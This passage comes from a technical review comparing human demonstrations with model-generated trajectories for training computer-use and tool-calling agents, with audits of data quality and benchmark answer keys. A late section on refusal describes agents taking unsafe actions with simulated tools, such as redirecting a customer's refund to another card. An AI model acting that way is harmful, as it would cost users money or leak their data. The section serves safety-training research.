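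Ou and colleagues suspect that the human tasks were too narrow. The 9,000 human steps came from about 1,000 tasks, while Synatra's method produces roughly one step per task, so the generated set probably covered about nine times as many tasks. Some tasks are also hard to record. An annotator needs a real order to demonstrate returning one, whereas a model can make one up. They still presume that human demonstrations are of higher quality if the collection is carefully designed.

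*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares generated and human trajectories on phone tasks. Its pipeline first clicks through apps, then has GPT-4o work out what task each click might serve and carry out those tasks. Models trained on 1,000 of these trajectories reached a little over 80% of the success rate of models trained on 1,000 human trajectories from AndroidControl. The two sets contained different tasks, and AndroidControl is also one of the study's tests, which may have favoured the human data.

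Sun and colleagues also tried having people write the tasks and GPT-4o carry them out. Student models learned less from 500 human-written tasks than from the same number of generated ones. A person writing instructions away from the phone can easily ask for something that isn't on it, and GPT-4o could misread what the person meant. The result counts somewhat against the view that experts should write tasks and leave demonstrations to models, although these writers weren't experts and GPT-4o was a weak teacher. In its strongest reported set-up, it completed only 23.7% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

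Teacher quality may explain much of the difference between these results. Gemini could complete 74.4% of WebVoyager's tasks within 30 steps, so its demonstrations were much more likely to be worth copying. *SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a robot-control model succeeded 56.7% of the time after learning from a largely scripted teacher and 97.7% after learning from the same number of human demonstrations.

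The largest reported advantage of generated data over human data comes from the least controlled comparison. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a desktop agent that already scored 26.3% on OSWorld. Training it on AgentNet's human recordings lowered the score to between 8% and 10%, while training the original model on 93,000 trajectories by Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model, raised it to 45.0%.

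The comparison kept only the student model and the test, OSWorld, the same. There were four times as many generated trajectories as human ones. Some of the generated trajectories began from OSWorld's starting set-ups, and nearly half used the LibreOffice programs that feature heavily in OSWorld. Most of AgentNet, the human dataset, comes from Windows and Macs, while OSWorld runs on Linux. The generation pipeline also used AgentNet's human-written tasks as examples of style.

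Training on AgentNet may have given a bad result partly because it disrupted a student that already had its own way of working. Training on generated data also lowered the student's score early on, to 11.7%, far below where it had started, before the score recovered. Training on AgentNet ended after about 750 updates, but the difference in training length isn't the main cause, because the student had reached 27.3% after a similar number of updates on an ordinary selection of the generated data. AgentNet with reasoning added did improve other students in OpenCUA's experiments, so the claim that it makes agents worse should be limited to this student.

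### Adding a model's decisions to human steps

The best result from combining people and models comes from a very small human dataset. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each task. They could discard a poor recording or change the task description to fit what they had done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning behind each action.

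At every step of every recording, the researchers also showed Claude the task, the screen and the person's earlier actions, and had it propose nine other decisions about what to do next. Let hₜ be everything up to step t, aₜ the person's action and aₜ⁽ʲ⁾ Claude's j-th alternative. Leaving out the reasoning text, fine-tuning maximises the sum over all steps of

log p(aₜ | hₜ) + Σⱼ₌₁⁹ log p(aₜ⁽ʲ⁾ | hₜ)

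All ten actions share the same history, which is always the human one. Claude's alternatives are never executed. Each recorded step gives ten training examples, for a total of about 27,000.

The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and tested the resulting agent, PC Agent-E, on 141 Windows tasks. For comparison, they had Claude attempt each of the 312 tasks ten times from start to finish.

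| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 of Claude's own trajectories | 26.2% |
| 312 human and 2,808 of Claude's | 26.9% |
| 312 human, with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |

Going from 14.9% to 36.0% is a relative gain of 141%. Claude, the teacher, completed 32.6%, so the student's lead is about five of the 141 tasks and could be luck. The gain from human recordings alone is about three tasks.

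The comparison with direct copying is fairly well matched. Both methods started from the same tasks and used the same student and format, with ten decisions or ten attempts for each human original. But the researchers seem to have trained on all 3,120 of Claude's attempts, including the failures. Since Claude failed about two-thirds of the test tasks, many of those attempts probably failed too. Removing them, as most pipelines do, would have made direct copying a stronger baseline. The human-only set had a tenth as many training actions as the others.

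The alternatives helped much more than simply pooling the two kinds of trajectory, which added only 0.7 points, because the model could suggest several sensible actions from each good position in the clerk's recording. In Dana's return, if a model works alone and opens order 5530 by mistake, every later step in its trajectory starts from the wrong order. If a clerk has already opened order 5571, the model only has to decide what to do next with the right order on the screen. It can suggest a useful action at the eighth step even if it would never have reached that step by itself.

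The alternatives also make up for a weakness in human data. Sun and colleagues found that people think of varied tasks but carry them out with a narrow range of familiar actions. Ten decisions at each step give the student several ways to continue, instead of the one habitual action in a recording.

MolmoWeb pooled whole trajectories, and its result was very similar to the pooled result here. Adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 generated ones raised the WebVoyager score by 0.7 and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 0.6. The paper reports both 21.9 and 21.4 on Online-Mind2Web for what appears to be the same full dataset, so the drop probably means nothing. Gupta and colleagues think the two sources taught different ways of using the web. People scrolled by varying amounts and sometimes scrolled a single panel within a page, while every scroll in the generated trajectories moved one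 full screen. A student trained on human data alone used both kinds of scrolling, but one trained on the mixture almost always scrolled by a full screen, which was far more common in the mixed data.

There was also less room to improve on WebVoyager, where the student trained on generated data had reached 67.8, against 74.4 for its teacher under the same step limit. On Online-Mind2Web the student was much further behind its teacher, at 22.0 against 34.8, and the human data still didn't help. The team nevertheless gave human demonstrations 23% of the final training mix, including recordings cut into short skills such as filling in a form. It chose the proportions by testing different mixtures, so it evidently found some use for the demonstrations.

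The result from PC Agent-E depends heavily on the student model. A 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 5.0% to 6.4% when trained on the same data. When He, Jin and Liu examined tasks that the large student had learned to do, they found better planning and more self-checking, but no significant gain in knowledge of the programs. Claude made nine-tenths of the decisions in the training data and wrote all the reasoning. The two human annotators contributed reliable routes through the tasks, which are useful but are not the unwritten expertise that supporters of demonstrations emphasise.

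*JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for API calls that follows the student model's own steps instead of a person's. The student proposes each step, and a judge decides whether it makes sense. If it doesn't, a stronger model replaces the step and the student continues from there. The stronger model also supplies the action to learn at each step. Training gives full weight to steps the student got wrong and a lower weight, between 0 and 1, to those it got right. On AppWorld and a test of office software, this beat training on the stronger model's own trajectories by up to 8 and 10 points, respectively.

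Like OpenCUA's recordings, JudgeMix's training data includes mistakes, but the student model made them, and each is paired with a correction. A person could in principle replace the stronger model, which Hsieh and colleagues call the "expert", but the study doesn't test this. With the lower weight set to zero, a clerk would need to provide an action only where the student had gone wrong, which would take much less of her time than recording whole returns.

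### API calls and real experts

Each of these comparisons used the same student model for human and model-generated data, but the comparisons differed a good deal in other ways.

| Comparison | Same tasks | Same amount of data | Who demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, matched test | Yes | Trajectories, but probably not steps | Crowdworkers |
| Ou and colleagues | No | Steps | Mind2Web's crowdworkers |
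| Sun and colleagues | No | Trajectories | AndroidControl's annotators |
| He, Jin and Liu, human against copied | Yes | No | Two annotators |
| Jung and colleagues | No | No | Students, crowdworkers and annotation companies |

All five concern clicking and typing. No known study makes a matched comparison of human and generated demonstrations for agents that call APIs, and none makes one in which the people were experts in the work. Studies of API calls tend to compare generated sets with each other. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), for example, fine-tuned one student model on three generated datasets. The comparisons involving GEM, APIGen-MT and TOUCAN are also between generated sets. Mercor's expert tasks and WorkGenesis's generated ones come closer to a comparison of experts and models, but the experts wrote tasks and criteria rather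 than demonstrations.

The missing experiment would not be especially expensive. A shop could take 1,000 past returns and have its clerks handle them through a simple screen with the same functions the agent has, such as `find_orders` and `create_return`. At API-Bank's $8 per dialogue, the recordings would cost about $8,000, perhaps several times that at an experienced clerk's pace. A teacher model would attempt the same returns in a copy of the shop's database, and the same program would check both sets. Either one model would add reasoning to both sets, or neither set would include reasoning. Access to the clerks and a realistic copy of the shop would probably be harder to get than the money.

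The test would need new returns, including routine ones and ones that, like the leaking kettle, depend on an unwritten rule. The teacher should also try again after a clerk has explained her unwritten rules in a few sentences. If a student trained on those new attempts did as well as one trained on the clerks' recordings, the shop would need the clerks' knowledge but not their demonstrations. If it still did worse on the unusual returns, the recordings would contain something the clerks had not managed to put into words.

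## Whether generated examples are correct, realistic and safe to learn from

In the experiment proposed for Dana's shop, one program would check both the clerks' returns and the model's. Generated data depends more on such a program. A customer complains when a clerk books a real return badly, but a mistake in an invented return stays in the training set until a check finds it. Critics say that many generated examples are wrong. They also doubt that invented tools and customers resemble real ones, and worry that an agent trained to finish every task will not refuse a harmful one.

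### How many examples are wrong

In an early audit, *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found very high error rates. They examined ToolBench, the dataset from ToolLLM, and the much smaller ToolAlpaca, both generated with ChatGPT. They defined six kinds of error and used ChatGPT to check every training example for each one.

| Error | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| The request lacks a necessary detail | 20.4% | 17.5% |
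| Parts of the request don't belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| The tools can't do what the user wants | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| An argument is missing, wrong or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| The calls leave part of the request undone | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one of these | 84.0% | 44.8% |

In one example, the user wants to create a temporary email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages. In another, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the agent looks up San Francisco. A student model that copies the second example learns to make up arguments.

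ChatGPT's verdicts were themselves imperfect, so Iskander and colleagues labelled 50 examples from each dataset by hand. Of the ToolBench examples that ChatGPT flagged, 89% had an error according to the hand labels (its precision), and it caught 95% of the faulty ones (its recall). These figures allow a rough correction:

true error rate ≈ share flagged × precision / recall

For ToolBench this gives 84.0% × 0.89 / 0.95, or about 79%, and for ToolAlpaca about 37%. Both figures include examples whose only fault is an unnecessary call, which wastes time but doesn't carry out the wrong action.

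ToolBench did worse than ToolAlpaca, even though ToolBench's calls ran on real services and a model generated ToolAlpaca's replies. Iskander and colleagues attribute this to ToolBench's longer requests and the unclear documentation of real APIs. When they trained models on small subsets that had passed their filters, the models did as well as or better than models trained on the full datasets.

More recent audits found fewer errors. *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when an agent should not call a tool, had about a tenth of its generated examples checked by hand after each change to the prompts. In the final round, 94% of 150 answers and 82% of 100 questions were acceptable. Questions that the available tools can't answer were difficult to generate, and the model occasionally wrote one that the tools could answer.

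In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, annotators checked 100 random requests each from the paper's own generated dataset and two others, APIGen and ToolACE. Without seeing the dataset names, they found all three about equally correct.

For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional customers, a program replayed the reference solution to each generated task. People then reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. Replay can confirm that a solution runs, but not that it does what the customer asked for.

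### What each check misses

The simplest check is to run the call, but that would accept order 5530 as readily as order 5571. Comparing the final database with a reference would catch the wrong order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits τ-bench's comparison with "eliminating subjectivity in outcome assessment", but somebody still has to judge what the reference should contain. If the reference for Dana's return wrongly lists the white kettle, the program will reject every correct attempt and keep the ones that make the same mistake.

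Reference solutions are wrong often enough to matter. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed attempts at banking tasks and found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the reference contradicted the bank's policy or the customer's instructions, or depended on a detail that both left open. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares manual and automated ways of finding such faults in τ-bench's airline tasks, including answer keys that conflict with the written policy. Replaying the reference doesn't expose an error if the same misunderstanding shaped both the reference and the replay, a problem that *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces in several tests.

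The final database also doesn't show what the agent told the customer, so τ²-bench checks some replies as well. Those checks can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and added $402 and $306 to get $708. The test failed the agent for not saying "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

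Some developers have no database to check, because the company won't give a model access to one or because the tools exist only as descriptions. For such cases, in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) have a model write a sequence of calls first and then a request that would require them, deliberately leaving some calls unmentioned. Dana's request might be "return my blue kettle", and the agent would have to work out that it needs to find the order first.

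Crouse and colleagues check each example by having a model predict the calls again from only the request and the tool definitions. They keep the example if every argument value in the original calls also appears in the new ones. This removes requests that don't match their calls, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that the model has both when writing the request and when predicting the calls.

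An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 5,000 of these conversations scored 27.0% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, up from 9.3% before training. The same model trained on APIGen-MT, whose pipeline checks a real database state, scored 69.1%. The difference can't be attributed to the database check alone, because APIGen-MT also used stronger teacher models than the open one Crouse and colleagues used.

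### Keeping only the correct steps

All these checks judge an attempt by its calls or its outcome, so a successful attempt can still contain bad steps. WebSTAR therefore filters individual steps. He et al. collected 16 attempts at each of 1,326 web tasks, and o4-mini gave each of the 267,000 steps in the successful attempts a score from 0 to 10.

o4-mini scores each step using recent screenshots and an enlarged view of the spot where the agent acted. It generates three alternative actions and lowers the score if any would clearly have been better. "Incorrect" steps therefore include some that were merely slow, such as scrolling when the answer was already on the screen. This makes the finding that fewer than half the steps were correct a little less worrying.

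He and colleagues don't delete the bad steps. The student still sees them as part of the history, but training only raises the probability of the good ones:

Σₙ mₙ log p(thoughtₙ, actionₙ | history)

The factor mₙ is 1 if step n scored above 5, and 0 otherwise. If the agent opens order 5530 by mistake and then goes back, the student learns to go back but not to open the wrong order. On Online-Mind2Web, a 32-billion-parameter student trained this way completed 23.8% of tasks, compared with 14.5% for one trained on every step.

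In *ComputerSD* (2026), the model Kimi K3 graded 34,188 steps that a smaller desktop agent took in both successful and failed attempts, and judged 59.9% of them incorrect.

Grading steps depends on the grader being able to recognise a good one. A model looking at a screenshot would approve of submitting Dana's return without a serial number, because nothing on the screen shows that the warehouse requires one.

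### Errors in human labels

Human data has errors too. While training phone agents, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) noticed that adding seemingly good human-recorded data from AndroidControl sometimes made their models worse. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, they concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was ambiguous or wrong. To find the faults, they took the tasks that three strong agents had all failed, had a language model diagnose each one, and asked experts to verify a large random sample of the proposed corrections. This method misses faulty tasks that at least one agent passed.

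AITW, an older phone dataset, had similar problems. *AMEX* (2024) hired people to recheck part of AITW's test set, and they judged a model's actions to be correct more often than the original labels.

| Data | Made by | Who looked for faults | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 84% |
| ToolAlpaca | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 45% |
| When2Call, questions | Model | People, in a sample of 100 | 18% |
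| When2Call, answers | Model | People, in a sample of 150 | 6% |
| τ-Emotion-Bench | Models | People, in all 580 tasks | 17% |
| AndroidControl | People | A model, with experts checking a sample | About 30% |

These percentages can't be used to rank people against models because each audit defined faults differently. One fault counted in AndroidControl is a label that lists only one action when several would have been right. Such a label is unfair to an agent being tested, but a student model can safely copy the listed action. An invented argument in ToolBench does more damage in training because the student copies it. Still, the table undermines the assumption that human labels are a clean standard that generated ones fail to meet.

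Human errors can also be useful, which is why Wang and colleagues accepted them in AgentNet. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a desktop agent, repairs inconsistent labels and badly timed screenshots in its human recordings before using them. It still collects human recordings because automated attempts are biased towards tasks that current agents can already do.

### Training on tools that never existed

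A correct example may still prepare a model poorly for real software. Szot and colleagues compared several generated datasets on AppWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent for student models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

| Student and tasks | No training | ToolACE | ToolAlpaca | SimSAT | SynthAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, normal tasks | 47.5 | 20.2 | 25.7 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| 4B, harder tasks | 14.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
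| 9B, normal tasks | 45.4 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 74.5 | 83.3 |
| 9B, harder tasks | 26.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 65.4 | 77.0 |

Training on ToolACE or ToolAlpaca hurt the students' performance, and ToolACE more than halved the 4-billion-parameter student's score on normal tasks. Simulated tools alone don't explain these losses, because SimSAT's tools are simulated too and its data quadrupled the same student's score on the harder tasks. The older datasets also contain much shorter and simpler tasks, which probably taught the students habits that don't work in AppWorld.

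Nvidia's Nemotron data supports this explanation. It contains 335,000 trajectories with simulated replies, compared with SimSAT's 13,506, but they are relatively simple and short. Szot and colleagues trained students of both sizes on the Nemotron data and gave each student four tests. In five of the eight results, the student scored lower than before this training. The largest drop was on BFCL, where the smaller student fell from 27.3% to 15.9%.

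SynthAPI, which runs real code, beat SimSAT on the harder tasks by 7.6 points with the smaller student and 11.6 with the larger one. These gaps don't show how much running real code helps, because SynthAPI's students also had about 34 times as many tasks, went through them four times and learned from a newer teacher model, GLM-5.2 instead of GLM-5.1. On BFCL, SynthAPI beat by 2.0 to 13.3 points three other pipelines that build working software. Szot and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the method either, because the other teams used smaller datasets and added reinforcement learning.

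The experiment with Agent World Model is still the better evidence on this question. It kept the tasks and tools the same and found that the advantage of working code varied widely between tests.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory2Task* that customers in generated conversations are often too cooperative and too sure of what they want. A real customer in Dana's position might leave out her order number, decide halfway through to exchange the kettle instead, or insist on cancelling an order that has already arrived.

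Their pipeline adds these complications in τ²-bench's retail environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the shop's tools and produces a working sequence of calls. Another model then invents a customer whose request leads to those calls, so that every possible task has at least one known solution. The team adapts the requests in three ways:

- Ambiguous customers leave out something essential, such as an item number, and provide it only when the agent asks.
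- Changing customers switch to a different goal or add another problem during the conversation.
- Infeasible customers want something that the policy or the tools don't allow. The agent passes if it makes the required checks, such as looking up the order, and avoids forbidden calls, such as cancelling a delivered order.

Seven leading models often failed these tasks. Training smaller models on successful attempts improved their performance with all three kinds of customer, and also in domains that the training data didn't cover. However, the customers follow a script that a model generates in advance, including Dana's change of mind. Wang and colleagues don't compare how often or in what way simulated and real customers change their minds.

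### A blind test without any humans in it

A blind test in *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that generated conversations can pass for human ones. The researchers generated extra shop and telecom conversations to test a system that picks out relevant tools for an agent. They showed three colleagues pairs of conversations, one generated and one from τ²-bench, and told them that a human had written exactly one in each pair. Excluding pairs on which they were unsure, the reviewers picked the generated conversation as the human one in 40 of 59 pairs (68%). Guessing would produce a result that high less than 1% of the time.

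But the τ²-bench conversations were synthetic too. They came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 play the agent and a simulated user plays the customer. In the published example, the τ²-bench customer opens by asking the agent to guess a famous poem, while the customer in Kher and colleagues' conversation wants a return label. The test shows that their conversations sound more natural than τ²-bench's, but not that they would pass for conversations with real customers. It also covered only the wording, because the researchers had hidden the tool calls.

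Even a genuine pass would show only that individual conversations look human, leaving open the bigger question of whether the whole set is representative. A thousand conversations could each sound exactly like Dana and all come from polite customers with one problem and their order number ready. A student model trained on them would be unprepared for other kinds of customers.

### Measuring how well a set matches real use

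*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring how well a generated set matches a real one. It scores validity (whether the calls and answers fulfil the request), fidelity (how closely the generated set resembles the real one) and diversity (how much the examples differ from each other). The framework is meant for test data, but developers could apply the same measures to training data.

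One fidelity measure compares how often each tool appears. If tool i makes up a share pᵢ of the real calls and qᵢ of the generated ones, the distance between the two sets is

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose 60% of a shop's real calls look up orders, 30% open returns and 10% arrange exchanges, while the shares among generated calls are 40%, 40% and 20%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two sets have no tools in common.

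Two other measures, precision and recall, roughly distinguish looking human from being representative. Precision is the share of generated examples close to some real one, and recall is the share of real examples close to some generated one. Wang and colleagues filled more and more of a set with copies of a single real request. Precision stayed nearly perfect because every request was real, but recall for the final answers fell sharply because the set covered less of what users had asked for.

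They also simulated a developer trying to add examples of tourist attractions that are too rare in the data, such as sports venues. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the full dataset has a diversity score of 0.72.

| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords swapped in existing requests | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generated with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
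| Generated with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Generated with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Swapping keywords was cheap but produced incoherent examples, such as a request for sports venues followed by a question about museums. The small models wrote valid examples that didn't resemble the originals. Only GPT-4o-mini did reasonably well on all three measures.

The "real" data in these experiments came from existing benchmarks, not customer logs. A shop could run the same comparison on its own logs. A rarely used API may have no logs, so a developer can measure how diverse the generated requests are but has no real requests to compare them with.

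More diverse examples can still train a better model. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* notes that US dollars dominate the currency arguments in ToolACE. Its method has a model propose several requests or argument values at a time and keeps those that add the most variety to the set. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 1,800 of these examples scored 85.2% on a single-turn part of BFCL, compared with 77.8% and 77.1% after training on equally large samples of ToolACE and APIGen. Since the three sets were about equally correct, variety probably explains much of the difference.

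### Requests that an agent should refuse

Most pipelines keep only attempts that complete the task. A student model trained on them gets thousands of examples of requests followed by tool calls and very few followed by refusals, so it may become more willing to act on harmful requests. For example, if someone who has a customer's email address asks for her refund to go to a different card, the model may agree because it was trained on so many successful returns. A developer can measure this effect by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

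Training examples in which no tool is called can change this behaviour. When none of the available functions fitted the request, the Llama model in the diversity study correctly made no call in 1.3% of cases before training, and in 92.9% to 97.5% after training on any of the three generated datasets. Those requests were irrelevant to the functions rather than harmful, but the result shows that tool-use training doesn't have to make a model call tools indiscriminately.

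Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAgent*, generated examples about harm. Their method, AutoSafe, starts with a set of tools and one of ten kinds of damage, such as a privacy leak or a financial loss. GPT-4o writes a user request that could lead to that damage. The request may be malicious, vague or innocent. An agent then works on the request with simulated tools until an evaluator, also GPT-4o, classifies its next action as unsafe.

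The pipeline stops there and keeps the conversation up to that point. The agent then chooses again. If that action is also unsafe, another model explains what is wrong with it, and the agent tries again. Once the evaluator accepts an action, the student learns to take it in that situation. Zhou and colleagues started from 500 generated requests. The table shows how often, in per cent, four student models acted safely before and after training.

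| Student | 50 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a safety test | 50 AutoSafe scenarios | 32 real terminal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 58.0 | 12.0 → 62.0 | 31.3 → 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 → 64.0 | 16.3 → 64.0 | 37.5 → 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 → 74.0 | 20.0 → 68.0 | 28.1 → 59.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 36.0 → 78.0 | 26.5 → 76.0 | 46.9 → 71.9 |

The real cases are the most persuasive, because annotators collected them by running commands on actual systems. The low starting scores in the other two columns are weak evidence of how safe the models were in general, because those tests came from the same process as the training scenarios, which works by leading an agent into an unsafe action.

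Human evaluators judged that the students completed more of the users' requests than before, so they didn't become safe by refusing everything. On the ToolEmu scenarios, the Llama 8B model went from 40.0% of requests completed to 91.8%. The students also improved in scenarios involving kinds of damage that Zhou and colleagues had left out of the training data.

The Llama 8B student handles some ToolEmu scenarios safely almost every time and others almost never. It acted safely 58% of the time in a single run, and in all five runs 54% of the time. If each run had independently had a 58% chance of being safe, all five would have been safe only about 7% of the time (0.58⁵). This pattern in the remaining failures suggests that the student needs examples of the situations it still gets wrong, not more of those it already handles.

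GPT-4o's judgement is the weak point. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On safety, agreement was 0.625 between human annotators and 0.512 between the annotators and GPT-4o. The team considers this reliable, but people and GPT-4o still often disagreed about what was safe. Because GPT-4o also chose the actions that the student models copied, some of the improvement may come from learning its preferences.

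Generating a scenario cost about 10 cents. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 0.3 hours per scenario, which comes to $6 to $7.50 at the wages they cite. They didn't train a student model on human-written safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would work better. None of the four student models had first been trained on ordinary agent trajectories, so the experiment also doesn't test whether safety examples can repair damage from that training.

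### What a reviewed sample can reveal

Many teams check generated examples by having people read a random sample. This works well for common errors, but the most dangerous examples may be rare. If a fraction e of the examples has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Share of examples with the fault | Chance that a sample of 100 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
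|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If reviewers read 100 trajectories from a set the size of SimSAT's and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of the set, or about 400 trajectories, could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level. Reviewers are more likely to find faults if they choose which trajectories to read. A shop might have people check every generated conversation that ends in a refund to a new card, but only a sample of those that look up an order.

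The calculation depends on reviewers recognising faults. An outside annotator would find nothing wrong with a return for a leaking kettle that has no serial number, however many the sample contained, while the clerk would probably notice the fault after the first few.
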